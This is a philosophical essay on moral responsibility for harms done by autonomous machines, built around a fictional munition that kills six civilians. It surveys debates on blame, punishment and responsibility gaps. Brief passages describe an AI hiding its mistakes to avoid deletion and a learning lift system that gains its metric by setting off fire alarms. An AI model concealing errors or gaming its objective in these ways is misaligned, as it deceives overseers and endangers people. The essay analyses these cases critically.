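In Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years. Her colleague Beth is easy-going until their dean has her brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with Ann's values. The two now reason in the same way, but Beth's devotion to work does not seem to be her own. Engineers give a robot its goals much as the brainwashers gave Beth hers, so Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that no product of engineering can have the autonomy that responsibility requires.

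The comparison between Beth and a new robot is not very close, because Beth had values of her own for the brainwashers to override and the robot has none. The robot is more like a small child, whose first values also come from genes and parents without its consent. One good reply is that the child can later revise those values, but this makes the argument depend on whether machines can revise their goals, which is a question about capacities after all. A robot that had learned from twenty years of experience and dropped some of its makers' aims would be a hard case for Hakli and Mäkelä. The munition is an easy case because it cannot revise its goals.

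### Resentment and feeling

P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), based his account of responsibility on how people react to one another. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you would resent only the second person, because resentment responds to the ill will or indifference that an action shows. With small children and the severely deluded, we mostly suspend resentment and take what Strawson called the "objective attitude", managing or treating them instead of arguing with them. On this view, a responsible person is roughly someone towards whom resentment can be appropriate.

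The munition bore no ill will and was indifferent only in the way a landslide is, though the families of the six civilians may well hate it. Lauwaert and Oimann add that anger is pointless if it cannot affect its target. They treat the ability to be affected as necessary but not sufficient for blame, since dogs have it too. They also point out that moral practices change, and that people may one day hold machines responsible. Such a change would settle whether machines can be blamed only if the practice needs no outside justification, which is one reading of Strawson.

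Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, starts from two standard requirements for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. This knowledge includes having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", understanding basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in plain cases. Himma argues that each requirement presupposes consciousness, and that it is rational to praise or blame only beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. The point about shame is similar to Lauwaert and Oimann's, and concerns what blame can achieve more than what the agent can do.

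Véliz argues that moral understanding depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must have felt some pain itself, though not necessarily the same kind. A person who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But for a machine that feels nothing, "values" are only weighted items on a list, and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. Véliz also points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse. She takes this as evidence that intelligence alone does not produce moral agency.

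Semler replies that people can understand many things they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler says that a person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their problem may be poor rational self-control.

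Semler admits that all of the examples involve people who have felt something, so Véliz can say that we can extrapolate to refugees and octopuses because we have felt a little pain ourselves. But she does not identify a mistake that an unfeeling agent would be bound to make. Her closest attempt is a program that would refuse to vaccinate children because it has a rule against making people cry. A feeling person who followed that rule would refuse too, so the fault is in the rule. Semler's argument about understanding seems stronger, but Semler concedes that it will not convince those who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, put emotion at the centre of responsibility. A machine without feelings might one day be open to blame if blaming means judging that an agent responded badly to its reasons, but it could not be if blaming means resenting the agent and hoping for remorse.

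The munition fails every one of these tests, so it cannot be blamed, whichever test is right. The choice of test matters for software agents that plan and explain themselves, because they may satisfy the test of reasons long before anyone knows whether they feel anything.

### Whether a machine can be punished

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by way of punishment. He imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that neither its programmers nor its commander can fairly take the blame if it really chose its own target, and then considers the machine:

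1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is an appropriate object of blame, and therefore of punishment.
2. Nothing counts as punishing an agent unless the agent suffers.
3. The suffering must move us morally, so that if the agent proved innocent we would feel that we had wronged it and owed it amends.
4. No existing or foreseeable machine suffers in this way.
5. So no such machine is morally responsible.

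Sparrow considers punishing a robot by docking its wages, confining it, giving it electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. This might satisfy a desire for revenge, but evidence of a mechanical fault would not satisfy a grieving relative who asks whether the robot has suffered enough. If engineers built a robot that suffered as we do, it would be a moral person, and sending it to fight would defeat the purpose of military robots, which was to spare soldiers.

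He compares such weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own choices, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children don't understand enough about what they are doing to deserve punishment. The comparison illustrates well how someone can make choices without being responsible for them. It fits less well with the emphasis on suffering, because children can suffer and are exempt from punishment because of their lack of understanding.

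Premise 1 is also doubtful. A woman whose brain injury has left her unable to feel pain or distress could still reason normally and plan a murder for money. Her inability to suffer from any punishment would not obviously make her blameless. Véliz might accept that it would, but many people would not.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what punishment is for. If it exists to give wrongdoers the suffering they deserve, Sparrow is right almost by definition. Zac Cogley, writing in The Gradient, points out that people also punish to deter, educate, restore trust and express condemnation. He imagines future robots with "machine guilt", a painless state that registers a wrong and its seriousness and causes the robot to revise its later choices. Cogley grants that treatment that harms nobody may not strictly be punishment, so he calls it "punishment*", but he argues that it could secure most of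 the same benefits.

**Deterrence.** A threat deters someone who foresees the penalty and wants to avoid it. The munition foresees nothing, and it exploded in the attack. Its software survives in every other munition of the same model. A government could scrap them all, but that would penalize and deter the army and the maker, who would lose money. A more advanced agent might consider the threat of deletion when it plans. But we threaten people because we cannot rewrite them, and developers can retrain an agent. An agent that behaves well only to avoid deletion would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

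A machine may be easier to reform than a human offender. Engineers can add thousands of pictures of farm vehicles to the training data, retrain the classifier and test it again. But they would do the same if the munition had hit an empty shed and hurt nobody, so blame adds nothing to the procedure. Cogley himself asks why we would not simply build robots that correct themselves when told they did wrong, and accepts that we might then never need to punish them.

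**Expression.** Some philosophers, such as Antony Duff, see punishment as a way of communicating condemnation to the offender, who ought to understand it and repent. Cogley thinks that a robot with machine guilt could take part in this, because it could acknowledge its fault and report that it was changing. Véliz calls punishing robots "mere staging", because locking up a robot punishes it only if it values freedom. Punishment also sends a message to victims and the public. If the government destroyed its whole stock of the munition in front of the families, it might show them that it took the six deaths seriously. That could be worth doing, but it would express something about the government's conduct, and the munitions would be only the means.

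Premise 2 therefore does not hold for every purpose of punishment. But this adds little to the case for blaming the munition, because engineers can repair it without blaming it, and only the people around it can notice a threat or a rebuke.

### The wish to punish

Many people want to punish machines anyway. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one story in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war. The story described this agent as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. The researchers found similar results in a demographically representative sample of 244.

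Participants used a four-point scale, apparently from 0 to 3, to rate the agent's responsibility, the punishment it should receive and its awareness of what it was doing.

| Mean rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish machines a fair amount, though they thought machines were barely aware of their actions. Those who read about machines also answered questions about the purposes of punishment, on a five-point scale that apparently ran from −2 to +2. They tended to deny that punishing the machine would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75), but thought it could learn from its wrongdoing (+0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55). Without these, a court could not fine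 a machine or take away its liberty.

Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest. The standard deviation of their answers about punishment was 1.28, whereas an even spread over the four possible answers would have given about 1.12. The answers must have clustered towards the two ends, with many people wanting no punishment and many wanting a lot, so part of the conflict is between different people. Those who thought punishment would deter the machine tended to want more of it, as we would expect if they were being consistent, but the correlation (0.34) accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine even though they doubted that punishment would work.

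Participants' belief that the machine could reform had essentially no correlation with how much they wanted to punish it (−0.02), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were trying to improve it. They also assigned responsibility and punishment to the people and firms around the machine, such as its manufacturer. This is mildly reassuring given Véliz's fear that blaming algorithms will let their makers escape responsibility.

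A short written story differs greatly from a real injury, and the setting seems to affect whether people blame or punish a robot. *People may punish not blame robots* (2021) describes three studies with a robot that admitted its wrongdoing. In the two online studies, participants were more inclined to punish an unemotional robot than to blame it. In the laboratory study, they were unwilling to do either.

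People did blame a robot they met face to face in an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, which Cogley cites. The robot, Robovie, judged a game in which players had to find seven objects, and it insisted that they had found only five when they had found more. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none said the same of a vending machine. Hidden experimenters were controlling Robovie, but 71% of the players believed it was running on its own. This suggests that people's readiness to blame a machine is poor evidence that it deserves blame.

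John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want retribution but no target deserves it. He worries that they will blame human scapegoats.

### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders define an agent without reference to mental states. They call an agent morally *accountable* for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and morally *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states. We could then identify the system that caused a death, and correct or remove it, without resenting it or settling whether it has a mind.

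Véliz objects that morality is about evaluation, so we cannot call something a moral agent and then decline to evaluate it as a responsible one. This seems right about the word "moral", but much of the proposal still works without it. After the attack on the farm vehicle, investigators can find out whether the recognition software or a jammed fin was at fault, and withdraw whichever part failed. Aircraft investigators routinely do the same without thinking of a cracked turbine blade as a wrongdoer. Calling the blade "accountable" is also misleading, because an accountable person owes somebody an explanation.

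People can give a better explanation if the machine keeps good records. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a robot's sensor data and internal states, as a flight recorder does on an aircraft. A person would still have to give the families the explanation, but could use these records to tell them what the munition detected and how it classified the vehicle.

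### The comparison with companies

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defends the stronger view that a machine could be responsible in the full sense. He requires the agent to meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control, and also to be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them. He thinks some companies meet these conditions. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and they are "conversable", Philip Pettit's word for agents whom we can challenge with reasons and who can give reasons in return. None of the conditions requires a biological body, so a machine could in principle meet them too. List also suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

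He thinks that blaming only individuals can leave some responsibility unaccounted for. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 with the loss of almost 200 lives. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. He does not argue, however, that machines must be responsible because it would be convenient to have someone to blame. A hurricane that does enormous damage is not to blame for it just because no human is at fault.

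Lauwaert and Oimann read the same disaster differently. They think several people were to blame, and that the difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved. One man had gone to sleep and left the ferry's doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had left out warning lights. Lauwaert and Oimann may well be right about the ferry, but that would not refute List, whose conditions do not concern whether any blame is left over.

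List wants regulators to permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring responsibility can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the recipients responsible. That seems correct for blame. An officer who signs a form accepting blame for whatever a weapon does may have to resign, but the signature does not make him guilty of an error he could not have foreseen.

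Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. Companies have human members, a difference that mattered for action and probably matters most for blame as well. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses the view that Britain's National Health Service was culpable as a group for knowingly giving patients contaminated blood products and covering it up. When the public condemns the health service, people in it read the criticism and can feel ashamed, apologise sincerely, and change the rules. A machine has no such members, because its makers and users are not part of it.

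List acknowledges in his notes that people *constitute* a company but merely cause a machine to exist and behave as it does, and that a company may be able to respond to reasons only because its staff can. He answers that what matters is whether the whole can respond to reasons, and that engineers might produce this ability in some other way. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that responding to reasons is enough, but not to Himma or Véliz, who require feeling, because a company has members who can supply the feeling and a machine does not. For this reason, Semler, who rejects the requirement of feeling, avoids arguing from the example of companies.

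Hakli and Mäkelä also reject the idea that the munition and its human crew could form a single agent that shares the blame. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot share in the responsibility of a group that includes humans either. The army that bought and launched the munition is a more ordinary group, and it has officers who can read the findings about the six deaths, feel ashamed of them and change how they use the weapon. The comparison with companies therefore gives us much better grounds for blaming the army than for blaming the munition.

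## Finding a responsible person, and the argument that there may be none

The munition cannot be blamed for the six deaths, but several people helped cause them. People trained and tested the recognition software, a commander approved the attack, and an operator launched the munition. Since 2004, some philosophers have argued that with machines of this kind, each of them may have a good excuse.

### Losing the ability to predict

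*The responsibility gap*, the 2004 paper by Matthias that named the problem, starts from how we ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as the manual specifies takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility with it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

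Matthias argues that machines which learn during use upset this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict how it will behave.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict how it will behave.
4. So nobody has enough control to be responsible for what such a machine does.
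5. We cannot do without these machines, so society has to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a technician steers it by radio from Earth. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible in this case and that society bears the loss. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself. Whenever it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it later avoids ground that looks difficult. It still falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that led it there. The programmer can argue that the method was sensible, that the code was correct, and that the vehicle relied on things it had learned on Mars, which were not in the original program.

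Nobody is hurt in Matthias's Mars example, so it is easy to accept that nobody is responsible. In his other examples, machines harm or inconvenience people. An advanced version of Sony's robot dog learns that it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. A lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a programmer who prevented all of them would also prevent the learning.

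If the maker froze the munition's software before delivery, the munition does not learn in use, so the argument does not strictly apply. But Matthias also stresses that nobody can inspect a trained network to see what it has learned and what it has missed. Nobody could have predicted that the munition would mistake this particular vehicle for armour.

### Ruling out each candidate

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. In his case of the weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers, he stipulates that nothing malfunctioned and that the weapon understood the situation and acted for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

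The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that they neither encouraged nor could predict. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for such choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

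Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is unreliable. But he thinks it doesn't fit a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. That leaves the machine, which he rules out because nobody can punish it.

His comparison with child soldiers is about control, not reliability. Sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb, but the commander still would not control the child's choices.

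Sparrow then adds the premise that just war requires somebody to be able to answer for the deaths of the people we kill. We owe them this, and if nobody can answer for their deaths, we treat them like vermin. He accepts that nobody may be responsible for an occasional accident, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He concludes that using them is unethical, because an army that does so must either wrong the dead or punish an officer for something the officer did not control.

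This conclusion is mostly about future weapons. Sparrow knew in 2007 of LOCAAS, an American munition in development that would search 33 square miles for targets such as armour, more than three times the area in the farm vehicle case. He still thought the autonomous weapons of the day were morally like other long-range weapons that can go astray. The fictional munition in the farm vehicle case resembles these much more than it resembles a weapon with reasons of its own, so Sparrow's argument probably leaves its commander responsible.

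Lauwaert and Oimann use the comparison with child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion. They expect most of us to hold an officer responsible for giving a gun to a child who then kills civilians. Sparrow could answer that we are blaming the officer for recruiting a child, which is wrong whatever the child goes on to do. But that explains only some of the blame. We would blame an officer more for sending the child into a crowded market than for posting the child at an empty warehouse, because the officer could expect more deaths in the market.

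### How exact a prediction has to be

Matthias considers the reply that people can predict learning machines statistically. He answers in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not rule out errors, so it does not help us assign responsibility.

This is the least convincing step in his argument, because people who take risks can never be sure of the outcome. A man who fires a rifle into a wood where people walk cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, let alone whom. If he does, we blame him, because he knew what kind of harm he could cause.

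Lauwaert and Oimann make the same point about machines. Users of a self-driving car know, or ought to know, that it may hit a cyclist, and users of an autonomous weapon know, or ought to know, that it may kill civilians. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, adds that armies test their weapons before using them and will tell commanders how often the weapons malfunction. He thinks the reply also covers a weapon that "goes rogue" and attacks people it has identified as illegitimate targets, since a commander can foresee that a weapon may go wrong without foreseeing how.

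The case of the robot dog is no harder. Its maker may not have foreseen the galloping, but a company that sells a moving toy for use around children should consider that it might run into a child. Matthias concedes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, though he calls this "a different point". It is a different point only if responsibility for selling the lift can never extend to the damage the lift does, which he needed to show.

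The difficulty with this reply is deciding how broad a "kind" of harm can be. Everyone can always foresee that something bad might happen, and if that were enough, ignorance would never excuse anyone. A workable test is whether the description would have given the person a reason to take some particular precaution. "Something may go wrong" fails because it doesn't suggest any particular precaution, while "civilians may die" passes because it gives a commander reason to choose another area, wait for nightfall or send someone to look.

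A commander who foresaw the kind of harm that occurred cannot use ignorance as an excuse. But whether the commander deserves blame also depends on whether there was good reason to take the risk. A surgeon foresees that her patient may die, and we do not blame her if the operation was worth the risk.

### The choice to use the machine

The requirement of control also faces an objection. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car during the seizure, but she knew she might have one, could weigh that risk against her wish to drive, and drove anyway. They think few people would excuse her.

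Philosophers call this tracing, because we trace the harm back to an earlier choice that the person controlled. In the treadmill case, we similarly trace John's ignorance back to his throwing the instructions away. The commander may have had no control over the munition after the launch, but chose to approve launching something uncontrollable.

Tracing can justify only as much blame as the earlier choice deserves. Suppose the driver's medication had prevented seizures for ten years and her doctor had told her she could drive. Then she was unlucky, and calling her culpable would be harsh. Lauwaert and Oimann write that people who take risks accept responsibility for them. That is right if it means they have to answer for the result, but too strong if it means they are always to blame, since everyone who drives takes some risk of killing someone.

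Sparrow might object that we stop tracing responsibility back when a new agent makes a choice, as when we do not trace a murder back to the murderer's parents. But the murderer is a responsible adult, and it is much less clear that an agent that cannot bear responsibility can take it away from anyone else. If a man lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground, we blame him even though the dog chooses which child to bite.

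The tracing reply also matters for how armies behave. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. If the original gap argument were sound, they would be entitled to do so, and a commander could secure an excuse in advance by picking the least predictable weapon available.

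### What the commander controls

Himmelreich tries to answer the argument while keeping the idea that responsibility requires control. He even adopts a demanding definition, under which a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if, for some order, the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation where the commander gave that order and in none where the commander did not.

By this definition, the commander did not control whether the munition hit this farm vehicle. If the wind had been different or the vehicle had set off a minute later, the same order could have led to an attack on a tank or to no attack at all. But the commander did control the broader outcome that the army deploys the munition and it hits some target or none, which Himmelreich calls "probabilistic". Without the order, none of the possible attacks would have occurred.

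The disagreement comes down to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander did not control whether the munition hit this vehicle.
2. People are responsible only for what they control.
3. The commander is responsible for the munition's hitting this vehicle.

Someone who accepts Fischer and Ravizza's weaker account of control can reject the claim that the commander lacked control. Defenders of tracing reject the claim that responsibility always requires control. Himmelreich accepts both claims but rejects the third, holding that the commander is responsible for imposing a risk. On all three views, the commander is responsible for something.

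Himmelreich supports his view with a killer who operates a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies but is plainly responsible. This is not a very close parallel, because the killer wants somebody to die and makes sure of it. A better one is his mountain rescue commander, who sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing that the rescue is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was a good one. Himmelreich says that a commander who decided negligently or recklessly is also to blame.

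This solution has two difficulties. First, once launched, the munition must either hit some target or hit none, so controlling that "outcome" amounts to little more than controlling the launch. This makes Himmelreich's position closer to tracing than it looks. Second, he doesn't say how improbable an event can be and still count as part of the risk a commander controls.

The other difficulty concerns luck. Suppose two commanders launch identical munitions under identical conditions, and one destroys a tank while the other kills six civilians. On Himmelreich's view, both commanders are responsible for the same risk. Many people would find that fair to the commanders, but it does not answer the families' question of who was responsible for the deaths.

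### Blameless deaths and defective machines

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms done by autonomous machines are blameless, and that the people who designed, built or regulated the machines are indirectly to blame for the rest. In *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024), they go further and call the concept of a gap incoherent. One way to see the problem is that a gap is supposed to be a case where blame is appropriate but nobody is an appropriate target. If nobody deserves blame, it is hard to see how blame could be appropriate.

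They think the real defect is a "control gap". An autonomous machine has causal control over what it does, in the sense that its own workings steer it. Its makers ought to build it so that the remaining risk is morally acceptable, which means it should imitate the reasons-responsive control of a responsible person. A control gap exists when the machine falls short of this standard.

This describes the munition well. Where farm vehicles greatly outnumber armoured ones, more than a third of its attacks could hit farm vehicles, and no decent army would keep a human gunner with that record. Testers can find this defect before anyone dies, whereas a responsibility gap appears only afterwards. But finding the defect does not settle who is to blame. Once six people are dead, we still want to know who allowed the army to use a munition with that defect there.

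Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare intelligent machines to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anybody being culpable, and we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think we can treat intelligent machines in the same way, provided that the makers reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for such machines, so Simpson and Müller assume what they have to show. This criticism is fair, because engineers learned what precautions bridges need from many collapses. Feasibility is also a poor standard for weapons, because an army can always decide not to use a weapon, and even a munition made as safe as is feasible may be too dangerous to use on farmland.

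Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks technology has not created a responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of technology. Tigard therefore objects to both the pessimists, who want to halt these systems, and the optimists, who want to bridge the gap, since both assume that it exists. This flexibility is a reason to expect that people will find ways of dealing with such harms, but it does not settle who deserves blame for a particular harm.

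Kiener (2025) argues that artificial intelligence produces an abundance of responsibility, rather than the shortage people usually worry about. This seems right about the farm vehicle if responsibility means answerability. The commander, the operator, the test manager and the official who bought the munition can all be asked to explain themselves, and the harder task may be to stop each of them from blaming the others.

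### Many hands and missing evidence

People often say that "nobody is responsible" when they mean that nobody can tell who is. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame, but that person is long gone. Likewise, if a fire destroyed the army's records, investigators might never learn whether the commander had read the test results. They would lack proof, but how much the commander was to blame would still depend on whether the commander had read them.

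The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a harm. Suppose the people who collected the training images included few farm vehicles, the test manager used equal numbers of farm and armoured vehicles because it was convenient, the procurement officer never asked about the mix, and the commander was in a hurry. Each made a modest mistake, and the deaths would not have happened without every one of these mistakes. As with the ferry disaster, Lauwaert and Oimann would not call this a gap.

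These problems differ in what would remain unresolved if an investigator knew every fact. The lack of proof would disappear. In a case of many hands, the investigator could name the people at fault and would only have to divide the blame among them. In a true gap, she would find nobody at fault.

But many hands can sometimes produce a true gap. If every contributor acted reasonably, and nobody could have known how the contributions would combine, nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore regard many hands as an old source of gaps in culpability, one that existed in companies and bureaucracies long before machines could learn. Goetze's *Mind the Gap* similarly lists the dilution of agency in large design teams as a separate cause from the causal distance between designers and what their systems eventually do.

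*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing the concept into "epistemic responsibility gap", for cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and "control misalignment", for defects in control. The distinction would be useful in an inquiry because the two problems need different remedies. Better record-keeping helps with proof, and assigning one named officer to check the test conditions helps when responsibility is spread across many people, but neither improves the munition's ability to recognise tractors.

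### Wanting someone to punish

Even if somebody is a little to blame, the victims may want much more punishment than that person deserves. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. When people suffer a wrongful harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
2. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more such harms.
3. Often neither the robots nor the people who made them will deserve that punishment.
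4. So people will often want retribution when nobody is a fitting target for it.

Danaher bases the claim about what people want partly on experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people tend to match punishment to how blameworthy the offender was, even when they say they favour deterrence. This fits with the survey by Lima and colleagues, in which people wanted to punish machines but doubted that it would work.

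Danaher holds that retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. A slightly careless programmer would deserve some criticism but nothing in proportion to six deaths, and in a large team each person's share may be smaller still. Danaher can therefore agree with Lauwaert, Oimann and others that somebody is responsible and still maintain that there is a retribution gap.

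He was writing about civilian robots and set military cases aside, but the argument applies to them fairly easily. A commander who misread "one in 100" may have been careless, but the families may want someone held responsible for murder.

A strict retributivist will object that if nobody deserves punishment, nothing has gone wrong when nobody receives it. Danaher accepts this, but says the problem is what frustrated people do next, such as finding a scapegoat. He considers closing the gap by treating the creation of any highly autonomous machine as reckless, but rejects this as unfair because we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way. He also does not want people to vent their anger on the robot, as Basil Fawlty does in the British comedy when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, because manufacturers would then have an incentive to design robots that draw blame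 away from the manufacturers.

Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that a gap would matter much even if there were one. Engineers can often prevent a repetition by repairing the system, and a funeral can honour the dead without anyone being punished. Sparrow would answer that relatives are also owed the reasons for the death, which a funeral does not provide. In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher even argues that some gaps are welcome, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. That might comfort a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, but the argument is much weaker for commanders, because their sense of that burden helps protect civilians.

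### Missing explanations and neglected duties

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on guilt. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, and Matthias described only one of them, the gap in culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse |
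| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to others | The operator cannot tell the families why the munition attacked the vehicle |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to a public forum | A contractor keeps the software secret, so the defence minister cannot explain its errors to parliament |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | The maker's engineers think that protecting civilians is the army's job |

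An explanation can be missing even when everybody knows who is guilty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis, though she may be willing to answer and may have been right to use the system. Similarly, the munition's operator can explain why the army attacked armour in that area, but nobody may be able to explain why the munition classified a farm vehicle as armour.

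Public accountability can fail for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American states that used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits. When the software made mistakes, the contractors were sometimes unable or unwilling to explain why. A simpler algorithm would not have helped if the contractor still refused to disclose it.

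The gap in active responsibility comes before the harm. Some people do not realise they have a duty, like a manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on its users' privacy are none of her business. Others know their duty but lack the training to fulfil it, or the strength to resist pressure from superiors. This gap often makes a gap in culpability less likely. If the maker's engineers should have thought about civilians and did not, that failure is a reason to blame them, unless they had an excuse for not knowing better.

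### When a gap remains

The objections do not show that a true gap is impossible. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be one if the consequences were unforeseeable, and Zoe Porter, in a doctoral thesis at the University of York, treats unforeseen harms as the cases that lend the gap argument its force. "Unforeseen" is too weak, however, because careless people fail to foresee all sorts of things. For a gap in culpability to survive the objections, all of the following have to be true:

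- The harm was of a kind that nobody involved could reasonably have foreseen.
- The makers tested the machine as thoroughly as its known dangers required, and told its users what they had found.
- The people who deployed it had good enough reasons to take the risks they knew about.

Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap also requires that the harm come from something that can act but cannot be responsible, which excludes landslides, and that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

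Such cases are probably rare, but they are easy to imagine. Suppose the lift system in Matthias's office tower learned that waiting times fell whenever a fire alarm emptied the building, and began to overload a circuit that set off the alarm, and someone broke a hip on the stairs. If a caretaker had done this to shorten the queues, we would blame him. In 2004 the manufacturer might truthfully have said that nobody could have foreseen this. Today engineers know that learning systems often find unwanted ways to score well, so a manufacturer that failed to test for them would have little excuse. Responsibility gaps of this sort tend to close as people learn from the first few accidents.

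Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call even the first such accident a blameless harm and deny that it left a responsibility gap. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides think nobody deserves blame. Either way, the manufacturer still owes the injured person an explanation, and may owe money or choose to take responsibility anyway.

Weapons are unlikely to meet the first condition, because killing civilians by mistake is the most obvious way they can go wrong. Seumas Miller argues that even self-learning weapons, though unpredictable, may be acceptable to use under some restricted conditions. This fits the view that a commander does not need to predict each attack. The commander of the munition could know the search area, the time limit, the type of target and how much farm traffic to expect, and decide on that basis.

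Blame for the six deaths therefore depends on facts the case left open. If the commander knew about the farm traffic and relied on "one in 100" without asking how the maker got that figure, the commander deserves a good deal of blame, although a war crime would also require the mental element the law lays down. If the maker knew that the figure came from a test with equal numbers of each vehicle and did not disclose this, much of the blame shifts to the maker.

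But suppose the maker had tested realistic mixes and reported the results, scouts had found no civilians in the area that morning, and only the munition could have stopped an armoured column about to shell a town. Suppose also that the farm vehicle drove in ten minutes after the launch. Then probably nobody is to blame, though the commander should still explain the decision to the families. Even this would not be a responsibility gap if a careful human gunner could have made the same mistake, because we would have excused the gunner too.

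## Applying criminal law in peacetime

Suppose that the munition kills its six victims in peacetime, while its maker is demonstrating it to customers on a test range that includes working farmland. A test director approves the flight, an operator launches the munition, and it mistakes a farm vehicle for armour. Prosecutors would turn to ordinary offences such as manslaughter. They would have to prove every element of an existing crime beyond reasonable doubt, rather than just argue that somebody deserves blame. Those elements describe what people do and think.

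### Act, mind and punishment

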